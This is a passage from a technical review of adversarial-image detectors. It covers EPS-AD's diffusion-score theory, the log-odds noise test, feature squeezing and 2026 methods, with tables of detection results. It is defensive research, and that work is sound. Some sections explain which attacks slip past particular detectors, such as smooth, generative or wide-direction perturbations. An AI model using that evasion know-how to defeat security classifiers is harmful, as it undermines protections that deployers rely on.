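The variance of each component across natural images is a²s², and an attack shifts the vector by −aδ. If s = 0.01 and all the noise has σ = 0.1, the theorem gives a variance of 99, while the correct limit is 0.98. The two values nearly agree when s is much larger than σ.

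The corollary has a similar error in its chi-squared distribution, whose noncentrality should be ‖μ_S‖²/(2σ_S²) instead of ‖μ_S‖². With the corrected shift and variance, the noncentrality becomes ‖δ‖²/(2s²). None of these corrections reverses the conclusion that adversarial inputs have a larger MMD on average.

They do remove the explanation for EPS's advantage. In this model, the limiting EPS is the raw image with its mean subtracted, multiplied by a constant. The constant scales the attack and the natural variation equally, so the shift in any component is still δ/s natural standard deviations. With a finite number of copies, leftover noise makes the EPS slightly worse than the raw image. The uncorrected formulas lead to the same result. In this diffusion process, γ_t² + σ_t² = 1, so the ratio of shift to standard deviation never exceeds that of the raw image for any s up to 1.

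The predicted signal is also far too weak to explain the reported detection results. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the −1 to 1 scale. An attack that changes every value by 4/255 of the brightness range has length 1.74 on this scale, and adds (1.74/0.5)² ≈ 12 to the squared distance from the mean, in units of the pixel variance. Across natural images, this squared distance averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The AUROC would be about 0.54 for both the norm and a Gaussian-kernel MMD with many reference images, because both rank inputs by distance from the mean here. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.0000 for the EPS norm against PGD at this budget.

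Replacing EPS vectors with raw images in EPS-AD lowered its AUROC on ImageNet from almost 1 to about 0.71. EPS clearly helps detection in practice, but the theorem leaves out the most likely reason because it assumes equal, independent variation.

### Where a gain can come from

Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. They vary widely in overall brightness or the layout of large shapes, but very little in fine checkerboard patterns, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. For a Gaussian density with a different spread s_k in each direction k, the gradient at noise level σ, with γ_t = 1, has components

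−(x_k − μ_k)/(s_k² + σ²).

Every direction now has its own multiplier, which is largest where natural images vary least.

In a simple example with two directions, natural images have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and an attack moves the image by 0.03 in each direction. This size is realistic, because an attack that changes every pixel value by 4/255 moves the image by a root-mean-square 0.031 over any full set of perpendicular directions. In the raw image, the attack amounts to 0.03 standard deviations in the wide direction and 3 in the narrow one. It still barely shows in the raw image's squared length, because natural variation contributes about 1 and the attack adds only about 0.002.

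At a noise level of 0.01, the multiplier is about 1 in the wide direction and 1/(0.0001 + 0.0001) = 5,000 in the narrow one. The attack shifts the gradient by 150 in the narrow direction, where the natural spread is 50, and by 0.03 in the wide direction, where the natural spread is 1. The narrow direction now dominates the vector's length. In this example, the AUROC rises from about 0.50 for the length of the raw image to 0.97 for the length of the EPS.

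More noise makes the narrow direction harder to read, unless the detector averages many copies.

| Noise level | Copies averaged | Shift in the narrow direction | Standard deviation over natural images and noise | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 150 | 71 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | Unlimited | 150 | 50 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | Unlimited | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

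The last column is 0.03/√(0.01² + σ²/n) for *n* copies. It never exceeds 3, the value for the raw image, so EPS adds no information about any single direction. EPS gives more weight to the directions in which natural images vary least, so a simple measure such as length or distance detects a change there.

A real image can vary in thousands of directions, and weak signals in many of them add up. Suppose that 1,000 directions each have a natural spread of 0.03 and the attack moves the image by 0.03 in each. No single direction would reveal the attack. But if we divide each component by its spread and add up the squares, natural images give a total of about 1,000 with a standard deviation of 45, and the attack adds another 1,000, so detection would be nearly perfect.

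The multipliers also suggest why using several noise levels helps. Low noise gives the narrowest directions enormous weight, while high noise treats all directions narrower than σ about equally. The best level depends on the directions of the attack, which are unknown in advance.

### Measurements on real images

The two-direction example is a derivation, so whether it describes real detectors depends on how natural and attacked images vary. Its basic premise is sound. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) used principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions in CIFAR-10 and sort them by how much the images vary along each one. The first few of the 3,072 directions accounted for most of the variance.

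In *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) projected 1,000 natural CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 attacked with PGD at 8/255 onto the three widest and three narrowest directions. The two groups were indistinguishable in the wide directions but clearly separate in the narrow ones. They also found that FGSM put much more of its change into the narrowest directions than Gaussian or uniform noise did. The example, which moves the image equally in every direction, may therefore understate the signal from a real attack.

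An early detector used only this effect. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, divided each component by its natural standard deviation. They then took the components for the directions in which natural images vary least and measured how much these varied within an image. The AUROC against FGSM was 1.000 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Against an attack with many small steps, it was 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet. The detector uses fixed weights and a simple sum, so it doesn't need a diffusion model.

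The same detector was also perfect on MNIST, but that result is partly an artefact. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) traces it to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in natural digits but not in CIFAR-10 photographs. The last 74 directions in MNIST together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, so almost any change along them looks extreme.

It is less certain that a diffusion model's gradient follows the Gaussian formula. Wang and Vastola compared the gradients of three trained models with those of a single Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance as the training images. Above a noise level of 1.08, the Gaussian accounted for more than 99% of the learned gradient, but the fit was worse at low noise, and EPS on CIFAR-10 uses noise below 0.08. A mixture of many Gaussians fitted better at low noise, which suggests that the narrow directions differ from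 image to image. A diffusion model can treat faint speckle as unusual in a clear sky but ordinary in gravel, which fixed weights cannot do. This may be part of the diffusion model's advantage over the detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel, although no one seems to have tested the two on the same attacks.

The noise-level experiments of Zhang and colleagues test this more directly. Using FGSM with an L2 budget on CIFAR-10, they measured the AUROC of the length of a single gradient, taken at the input without added noise, and the AUROC of the length of the EPS.

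| Step t or last step T | Single gradient at step t | EPS up to step T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.802 |
| 20 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 0.622 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.514 | 0.967 |

Much of this agrees with the formula. At step 1,000, the noise is much larger than the spread of natural images in every direction, so the multipliers are all nearly equal and the gradient is almost exactly the raw image with its sign reversed. Its length should therefore be nearly useless for detection, which matches the results. The EPS keeps most of its power at T = 1,000 because the early, low-noise steps have much larger gradients and dominate the average.

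The AUROC of 0.235 means that after one step of noise, adversarial images usually had shorter gradients than natural ones. On ImageNet the corresponding figure was 0.225. If natural data were Gaussian and the attack did not depend on the image, adding a perturbation could only make the gradient longer on average, and the AUROC could not fall below 0.5. The Gaussian model therefore misses something at the lowest noise levels. One guess is that the diffusion model treats a faint perturbation as texture. It would then remove less of the added noise from an attacked image than from a smooth natural one, and its estimated gradient would be shorter.

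Adding noise also helps more than the formula predicts. With exact gradients for Gaussian data, the added noise only increases the variance, so a detector would work better if it evaluated the gradients at the unaltered input. But on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255, using noisy copies raised EPS-AD's AUROC against PGD from 0.927 to 0.964. This is plausibly because diffusion models are trained on noisy images, so they estimate gradients more accurately for noisy copies than for clean inputs.

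### A measure of unnatural change

How much an alteration changes the EPS depends on its size in each direction relative to how much natural images vary in that direction. An attack that leaves the label correct can shift the EPS as much as a successful one. Random noise also shifts the EPS, but probably less than an attack of the same length, because FGSM puts much more of its change into the directions where natural images vary least.

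Results on an adversarially trained classifier are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues note that such a classifier is hard to fool, so many of the attacked images in that test probably kept their correct labels. EPS-AD still reached an AUROC of 1.0000 against PGD at 4/255. This is an advantage if the aim is to detect any tampering, but if the aim is to reject only inputs that the classifier gets wrong, some of these detections are false alarms.

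The opposite error, missing an attack, is more serious. In the two-direction example, an attack confined to the wide direction would shift the EPS by only 0.03 natural standard deviations, however badly it misled the classifier. Such attacks are possible, at least on simple images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* describes adversarial digits that differ from natural ones only in the wider directions and evade the detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel.

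## Experiments with classifier outputs on fixed attacks

Detectors that use the classifier's outputs can catch an adversarial input even if its pixels look natural, because they depend on how stable the input's predicted label is under noise. Most of the well-known results come from experiments between 2017 and 2019, which used convolutional networks that newer models have overtaken and attacks that predate AutoAttack. The experiments are still worth studying because they measured in detail how adversarial inputs react to noise.

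### The log-odds test step by step

Roth and colleagues' log-odds test compares how noise affects an input with how noise usually affects natural images of the predicted class.

1. Make 256 noisy copies for each kind and size of noise. The kinds are uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian, and the sizes are spread over a logarithmic scale.
2. For the predicted class y and every other class z, average the change in the log-odds of z against y over the copies.
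3. Standardise this shift against natural images of class y, as described earlier, and subtract the threshold for the pair y and z. The standard deviation includes the variation between single noisy copies, so an average over 256 copies can be unusual even if its standardised value is well below 1.
4. Vote to flag the input if the result is zero or more for any z. Each kind and size of noise gets one vote, and the majority decides.
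5. If the majority flags the input, guess that its true class is the z with the largest result.

In the invented panda example, noise raises the log-odds of panda against gibbon by 0.9. Suppose that for natural gibbon photographs the rise has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardised shift is then (0.9 − 0.1)/0.5 = 1.6. If the threshold for this pair is 0.6, the shift exceeds it by 1.0 and the test flags the image. If the shift for "lemur" exceeds its threshold by only 0.2, the guess is "panda".

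Roth and colleagues chose the thresholds on held-out natural and adversarial images, aiming for the highest detection rate with under 1% false alarms. The test therefore depends partly on the attack, although it needs no trained detector. They guessed the true class better with a logistic regression trained on the standardised shifts of PGD inputs.

### Detection rates

The main experiments used PGD with 20 steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The corrected accuracies come from the logistic regression.

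| CIFAR-10 classifier | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Accuracy under attack | Corrected accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 2.6% | 92.7% |
| 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 14.5% | 67.6% |

On natural images, the correction lowered the wide ResNet's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, the test detected between 99.6% and 99.9% of adversarial images for five networks, at false alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Varying the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

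The test also worked against attacks not used to train the logistic regression. On the 7-layer network, it detected 96.1% of L2 PGD inputs with a 1.0% false alarm rate. It detected 91.6% of CW inputs, but with a 4.8% false alarm rate, so comparing detection rates alone understates how much worse it did on CW. Corrected accuracy was also lower for CW, at 77.9% compared with 92.9% for L2 PGD.

Roth and colleagues then weakened the attack by keeping only a random part of each perturbation. The weaker inputs were harder to detect, but fewer of them fooled the classifier, and the corrected accuracy hardly changed. In the 2017 experiments of Fawzi and colleagues, enlarging a perturbation also made it harder to detect. The two results need not conflict, because Fawzi and colleagues enlarged perturbations that already changed the label, which pushed the inputs deeper into the wrong class, while many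 of the weakened inputs were still classified correctly.

### The cone around an adversarial image

To see why the test works, Roth and colleagues measured the classifier's outputs on planes through a natural image and its adversarial version. One axis of each plane was the direction of the attack, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. Averaged over many such planes, the probability of the true class was low in a cone-shaped region around the adversarial image and higher on both sides. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost entirely perpendicular to the attack, so adding it to the adversarial image tends to raise the probability of the true class.

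On the straight line from the natural image to the adversarial one, the label changed on average 43% of the way along, so the cone extends well past the boundary. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial images were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones, at 0.37 against 0.27.

Adversarial images also stay close to their originals. At a budget of 8/255, the distance to the original was 0.075 times the distance to the nearest other image in the training or test set. Roth and colleagues therefore expected noise to favour the original class. This is a reasonable explanation for the direction of the shift, but it doesn't explain why the wrong class occupies such a narrow region.

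### How much noise the test needs

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a different network, ResNet-56. Their fixed attack took 50 PGD steps with a maximum perturbation of 8/255, but used the CW attack's loss function with a target logit lead of 50 over every other class. They also trained a small neural network as an alternative detector, using the logits of the original image and the average logits of its noisy copies as inputs.

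The table gives their detection rates for four sizes of Gaussian noise, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1.

| Noise standard deviation | Log-odds test, 1% false alarms | Log-odds test, 5% false alarms | Trained detector, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.2% | 55.4% | 97.8% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

The theory predicts the jump between the first two rows, because the average shift grows with the square of the noise size, while the sampling error grows only in proportion to it. Suppose an input has a gradient of length 10 and enough curvature that noise of σ = 0.1, on the scale from 0 to 1, shifts the log-odds by 1 on average. The smallest noise in the table, 0.005 on that scale, would shift them by 0.0025, with a sampling error of 0.0031 over 256 copies. Ten times as much noise would produce an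 easily detectable shift of 0.25, with a sampling error of 0.031.

In the last row, the shift probably measures mainly how extreme the original logits were, not how unstable the input is under noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 pushes about 92% of pixel values to pure black or white after clipping, so the copies contain almost nothing of the image and their average logits must be nearly the same for every input. An attack that aims for a lead of 50 logits would stand out by its original logits alone. The trained detector also receives the original logits, which may explain its 97.8% at the smallest noise size. The second row is therefore the best evidence that adversarial inputs are unstable under noise.

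Roth and colleagues found that noise never made the true class the most likely, while Hosseini and colleagues found a range of noise sizes in which it did. A simple vote among noisy copies could therefore correct the label in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments but not in Roth and colleagues'. The papers used different networks and attacks, so both findings may be right.

### Feature squeezing

An earlier method, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), used a few fixed transformations instead of random noise. They reduced the number of brightness levels in an image, replaced each pixel with the median of a small window, or averaged similar patches. The score was the largest L1 change in the class probabilities across these transformations. Xu, Evans and Qi set the threshold on natural images, aiming for at most 5% false alarms.

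The best combination of transformations detected 84.5% of successful adversarial images on CIFAR-10 with 4.9% false alarms, and 85.9% on ImageNet with 8.3%. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the method detected at least 98% of the images from each version of CW, but only 55.0% from the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random starting point, and 20.8% from FGSM. Each of these rates comes from only about 50 images, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

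Surprisingly, the method did worst against two of the earlier attacks, FGSM and BIM. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because these attacks make larger changes than CW, and squeezing works best on small ones. The detection rate also depends on the threshold. When they lowered the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28% to compare the method with another detector, the detection rate fell to 61.9%.

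Roth and colleagues compare their log-odds test's 99% detection rate against PGD on CIFAR-10 with 55% for feature squeezing. On ImageNet, the rates are 99% and 64%. The comparison is rough because the networks differed and each group made its own adversarial images. But the log-odds test also had the lower false alarm rate, and differences in set-up alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Feature squeezing did better against CW, detecting all the L2 CW images on CIFAR-10, while the log-odds test detected 91.6% at a similar false alarm rate.

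### Stability under noise and closeness to a boundary

Yu and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they ran feature squeezing and their own detector on the same ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-101. They expect natural images to be stable under random noise but only a few gradient steps from a decision boundary, so their detector flags any input that lacks either property. An image can have both properties because so few directions lead quickly to a boundary that random noise almost never moves the image along one.

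The noise check alone perfectly separated natural images from adversarial images made by a fixed attack that aimed for ordinary confidence in the wrong class. The second check, which counts gradient steps, gave about the same number for both. Yu and colleagues added it mainly for informed attackers, who can push an image so deep into the wrong class that noise doesn't affect it, but a fixed attack can also push an image that far.

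The table shows detection rates at 5% false alarms against fixed attacks with two L∞ budgets, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack and budget | Feature squeezing | Detector of Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.03 | 66.9% | 97.6% |
| CW, 0.03 | 30.4% | 98.1% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 57.2% | 89.6% |
| CW, 0.1 | 1.4% | 57.0% |

A budget of 0.1 is large and often leaves visible distortion. At this budget, feature squeezing flagged fewer CW images than random flagging would, so those images must have been more stable than most natural ones. Yu and colleagues note that CW's loss function moves images much farther past the boundary. This also explains why feature squeezing did so badly here after detecting nearly every CW image in its original tests. How far past the boundary an attack's images end up depends on the budget and settings, so the attack's name is a poor guide to it.

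The two properties do not hold equally well for all data. A CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet classifier, and natural CIFAR-10 images were farther from a boundary, relative to their size, than ImageNet images were. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend their detector only where natural images have both properties.

### Detectors from 2026

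Recent detectors use the same kinds of measurement with fewer copies. The simplest is for medical images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add Gaussian noise to a scan eight times and take the median change in the classifier's output. They flag the scan if its output moves towards the other class by more than two standard deviations, as calculated from the changes for natural scans. Across three kinds of scan and three networks, including a vision transformer, they detected an average of 94.8% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the shortest path across a decision boundary.

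Several choices made the task easier. The attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which leaves an image just inside the wrong class, where noise can easily change the label back. Noise almost always restored the original label, which is also more likely with only two classes. The main results leave out failed attacks and scans that the classifier had already got wrong. For one network on chest X-rays, a separate analysis that included both gave a detection rate of 86.1% and a false alarm rate of 3.0%.

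Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also tried five noise sizes on the attacked test images. A standard deviation of 0.03 worked best overall, but 0.01 worked best for DeepFool, whose perturbations were smaller. A defender who does not know the attack can't choose the noise size this way.

The detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the input with a single altered copy and uses the difference between their outputs to estimate how fast the outputs can change. An adversarial input within an L2 budget ε must be within ε of a boundary, because the natural image it came from is on the other side. Its margin is therefore at most about the rate of change times ε, and the detector flags any input whose margin is that small.

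On ImageNet with a vision transformer and ε = 0.1, this approach detected 100% of adversarial images with a 3.6% false alarm rate. An earlier detector, Attack as Defense (A²D), detected 89.5% with an 11.2% false alarm rate. The attack budget was small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 2/255 produces an L2 change of about 3, which is 30 times this budget. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5, one version of the detector flagged 93.6% of natural images with an ordinary network and 32.2% after adversarial training. This is expected if natural images are themselves close to decision boundaries.

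A²D and the detector of Yu and colleagues both attack the input again and measure how hard it is to change the label, but they use the result in opposite ways. As Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) explain in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, A²D flags inputs whose label changes with unusually little effort, while Yu and colleagues flag inputs whose label takes unusually many steps to change. Either rule can work on attacks that leave their images at a suitable distance from the decision boundary, but neither holds for adversarial images in general.

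Some detectors combine noise with other mild changes to the input. The detector in *AEGIS* (2026) uses flips, warps, blur, compression and other random changes. It measures how often the label changes, how much the network's outputs differ across the altered copies, and how stable the network's internal features are.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether classifying slightly altered copies of an input is worth the extra computation. They applied six mild changes, such as a small rotation, blur or Gaussian noise. Their score combined the share of copies that kept the label with the average change in the highest class probability. Against PGD with a budget of 2/255, this score had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the highest class probability of the unaltered input. The latter was low because the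 classifier tended to assign a higher top probability to attacked images than to natural ones.

For ordinary mistakes on natural images, the copies were no help. The highest class probability predicted these mistakes better than the consistency score for every family of models. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. A copy can get a new label only if the changes in two logits add up to at least the margin, which implies

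margin ≤ √2 · (length of the change in the logit vector).

The original output already gives the margin, so the noisy copies can add information only if the logits of misclassified images move by a different amount than those of correctly classified images with the same margin. At a fixed margin, the size of the movement predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Instability under small changes is therefore not a general sign of a wrong label, and detecting attacks is a separate problem from detecting mistakes.

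### Adversarial inputs in general or PGD-like attacks

Most of the evidence above comes from PGD and similar attacks, so the signal might be a trace of how these attacks search. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-like Adversarial Attacks*, found a different signal that clearly is such a trace. They run several steps of BIM from the input and compare the gradients of the logits across those steps. If the input came from a PGD-like attack, the new steps continue that attack, and the gradients stay more closely aligned than they do for a natural image.

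Without being given the perturbation budget, the detector caught 30.9% of BIM images on CIFAR-10 and 49.1% on ImageNet with a transformer, at false alarm rates of 1.5% and 2.0%. At the largest budget, 16/255, the detection rates were 79.2% and 97.9%. Detection was close to the false alarm rate for CW and two other attacks that search for small perturbations, and it was also low for most attacks without access to the classifier's gradients. Changing only the loss function in BIM reduced detection on CIFAR-10 from 30.9% to 2.1%.

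The signal also disappeared when Zhou and Patel replaced the BIM steps with random noise. This is compatible with the log-odds test because the two methods measure different things. In the earlier example, where the gradient has length 10, an average shift of 1 at σ = 0.1 requires the second derivative of the log-odds to average only about 0.065 over all directions. If the second derivative is the same in every direction, noise of that size turns the gradient by only about 2 degrees. The small effects of curvature add up across directions in the average log-odds, but they would barely change a comparison of gradient directions.

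The log-odds test is less specific than this, because it also detects L2 PGD and most CW images. DeepFool uses yet another search method, and the medical detector caught 95.4% of its images. But all these attacks use the gradients of the classifier they target. The main fixed-attack experiments with the log-odds test do not cover black-box attacks, which use only the classifier's outputs, or transfer attacks, which use another model's gradients.

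These attacks could behave differently because they may leave an image in a different place. Morimoto and colleagues try to recover the true class of an adversarial input by attacking it again until its label changes. They expect this to be harder for black-box attacks that end far from a boundary. Recovering the true class of such images with noise should also be harder, unless the surrounding region curves towards that class. Detection depends on where an adversarial image lies relative to the boundary and on the shape of the region around it, and the attack's search method affects detection mainly by changing these.

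## Experiments with diffusion-model scores on fixed attacks

A detector based on density gradients depends on the traces an attack leaves in the pixels, regardless of where the image lies relative to a decision boundary. Later experiments confirm that EPS-AD detects most gradient-based attacks almost perfectly, but they also show that it can miss smoother or smaller alterations and flag harmless random noise as an attack.

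### How EPS-AD was tested

Zhang and colleagues used two existing diffusion models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. They computed each EPS from one noisy copy of the image at each of 20 noise levels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. They ran 12 attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The iterative attacks took five steps, each a fifth of the budget. Each test used 500 natural images and 500 adversarial images made from different photographs.

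The kernel, which must be trained, passes two EPS vectors through a small convolutional network, uses a Gaussian kernel to compare the outputs, and combines this similarity with that of the original vectors. Its training set contained 10,000 natural images, 10,000 FGSM images and 10,000 images from an L2 version of FGSM, with a budget of 1/255 for both attacks. The kernel has therefore already learned from 20,000 images altered by FGSM-type attacks before it is tested on the attacks Zhang and colleagues call "unseen", and most of the 12 attacks are related to FGSM.

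An L2 attack budget of 4/255, spread over a whole 224 × 224 image, would change each value by only about a hundredth of a brightness step. Zhang and colleagues therefore presumably scaled the budget with the size of the image.

### Results against earlier detectors

Three of the older detectors in the comparison, based on kernel density (KD), local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and Mahalanobis distance (MD), train a simple classifier on the target network's internal features. A fourth, LiBRe, makes the network Bayesian and uses its uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs. The results are AUROCs on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

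| Attack | MD | LiBRe | Length of a single gradient | Length of EPS | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.879 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.984 | 0.927 | 0.721 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| BIM, L2 version | 0.983 | 0.921 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack | 0.952 | 0.872 | 0.915 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

EPS-AD also scored 1.0000 on the other seven attacks. On CIFAR-10 it scored at least 0.999 on all 12 attacks, but that test was easier, since even the length of a single gradient scored at least 0.967 there.

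A budget of 1/255 on ImageNet is a harder test, because it allows a change of only one brightness step per pixel value. EPS-AD scored between 0.955 and 0.9997, while the best of the four older detectors scored between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the attack. This is the strongest evidence that EPS-AD detects changes that other methods miss. However, the kernel was trained at this same budget, and the two training attacks had the highest scores, 0.998 and 0.9997. The lowest scores were 0.955 for CW, 0.956 for TIM (an attack described below) and 0.964 for PGD, so the kernel works somewhat better on the attacks used to train it. At larger budgets, every score is too close to 1 to show this difference.

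EPS-AD does not use the classifier, so changing the classifier should not affect it much. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training the older detectors on ResNet-50 and testing them on images made to fool ResNet-101. MD's AUROC against PGD was 0.770, down from 0.977 in the table, and EPS-AD's was still 1.000.

EPS-AD can work with a diffusion model trained on a different dataset from the one being tested. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ImageNet diffusion model gave AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.999, about as good as the CIFAR-10 model's 0.973 to 0.9997. EPS-AD therefore seems to rely more on fine detail that photographs have in common than on the appearance of objects in a particular dataset.

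The weakest result at 4/255 is also consistent with the theory. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, EPS-AD scored 0.961 on the translation-invariant method (TIM) and at least 0.999 on the other 11 attacks. TIM is designed to find a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted versions of an image, in practice by blurring the gradient. This makes its changes smoother, which the theory predicts will make them harder to detect.

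### What the gradients, the kernel and the noise contribute

EPS-AD combines density gradients, a trained kernel and added noise. The AUROCs below are for the combinations Zhang and colleagues tested against the L2 version of BIM on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Input to the detector | Length of the vector | Trained kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | Not tested | 0.713 |
| Single gradient | 0.676 | Not tested |
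| EPS | 0.717 | 1.000 |

Neither EPS nor the kernel works well here without the other, although the length of EPS alone is almost enough for PGD at 4/255, where it scores 0.998. At 1/255, the length alone scores 0.615, and adding the kernel raises this to 0.964.

The result for raw images is between 0.710 and 0.718 for all 12 attacks, and doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 raised it by less than 0.005 each time. If the kernel were responding to the perturbation, doubling the budget should have raised the result more. The kernel may be responding to some other difference between the two groups of images, so 0.71 is not a reliable measure of how detectable the attacks are in raw pixels.

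PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random starting point, but on ImageNet the length of EPS, which needs no training, scored 0.998 for PGD and 0.922 for BIM. For the L2 versions, it scored 0.999 and 0.717. PGD takes only five small steps here, so much of its random starting noise remains in the final image. The length of EPS seems to detect that leftover noise more easily than the part of the perturbation that fools the classifier. A defender who tested only PGD would therefore overestimate how well the untrained score works.

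The noise that the detector adds contributes the least. Zhang and colleagues removed it by evaluating the gradients for all noise levels at the unaltered image. Adding it back at 1/255 on ImageNet raised the AUROC by an average of 1.9 points over the 12 attacks. The L2 version of BIM gained the most, from 0.944 to 0.993, and for PGD the noise halved the remaining error. These gains matter because a detector's usefulness depends on small errors, but most of the signal is present without noisy copies.

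The ablations do not include EPS with an ordinary Gaussian kernel, or a plain classifier trained on the same 30,000 EPS vectors. The maximum mean discrepancy may therefore matter less than the network inside the kernel, which was trained on plenty of examples.

### Too few and too many noise levels

The last noise level, T, strongly affects the results. The next table gives AUROCs for the L2 version of FGSM at 4/255.

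| Last step T | EPS-AD, CIFAR-10 | EPS-AD, ImageNet | Length of EPS, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.511 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.699 | 0.566 | 0.437 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.691 | 0.622 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.748 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.819 |

With one noise level, EPS-AD does no better than guessing, even on an attack its kernel was trained on. But the length of a single gradient at the unaltered CIFAR-10 image scores 0.951 at the same step. A single draw of even very faint noise is therefore enough to hide the signal, and the detector has to average several noisy copies to recover it.

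Using too many noise levels hurts detection less than using too few. On CIFAR-10, EPS-AD still scored 0.987 with all 1,000 levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to attacks shifting the gradient less at high noise. The decline is small because the low-noise gradients still dominate the average.

T controls both the number of copies and the strength of the noise, so these results cannot separate their effects. A test with 50 copies at one low noise level would show whether EPS-AD needs a range of levels or only enough copies. The best T also differs between datasets. T = 20 works best on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it gives 0.992, but only 0.750 when the pictures are reduced to 128 × 128 pixels.

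### Attacks made with generative models

All the attacks so far build a perturbation from a classifier's gradients or by trial and error. Other attacks use a generative model to make changes that look more natural. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares EPS-AD with its own detector on both kinds of attack, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

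Perturbation Forgery trains an ordinary image classifier to recognise artificial perturbations. It first fits a Gaussian distribution to the perturbations of a common attack such as FGSM. In each training batch, it randomly shifts the distribution's mean and covariance and draws new perturbations from the result. It keeps only the parts that fall on edges within the most prominent regions of the image, and adds them to half of the natural images. The classifier therefore trains on a wide variety of local perturbations without any real adversarial images.

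On eight gradient-based attacks at 4/255, EPS-AD scored between 0.992 and 0.9998, and Perturbation Forgery between 0.986 and 0.994. EPS-AD scored higher on six of the eight. This usefully confirms the original results because it comes from a group with a competing method and uses ten-step attacks instead of five-step ones.

The results for generative attacks were very different. CDA, TTP and M3D use generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies. Diff-Attack and Diff-PGD use diffusion models.

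| Attack | EPS-AD | Perturbation Forgery | Perturbation Forgery without the edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| TTP | 0.700 | 0.968 | 0.724 |
| M3D | 0.727 | 0.936 | 0.698 |
| Diff-Attack | 0.470 | 0.922 | 0.523 |
| Diff-PGD | 0.151 | 0.922 | 0.555 |

EPS-AD usually scored the Diff-PGD image as less suspicious than the natural one. The attack's diffusion model may remove faint grain and other irregularities from the photograph, which would bring the image closer to a diffusion model's typical output than the original was. Reversing the score would catch Diff-PGD but make PGD nearly undetectable. A defender could try flagging images with unusually high or low scores, but this would cause more false alarms.

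The last column suggests that the failures may also come from training EPS-AD's kernel on dense perturbations. For that column, Wang and colleagues removed the filter that confines artificial perturbations to edges, so their classifier learned from denser noise. It did well on CDA, whose changes are spread over the whole image, and poorly on the other four attacks. EPS-AD has almost the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and its kernel was trained on FGSM, which alters nearly every pixel. The EPS vectors may therefore contain some of the information needed to catch TTP or M3D, but the kernel hasn't been trained to use it. Training the kernel on sparse perturbations would test this.

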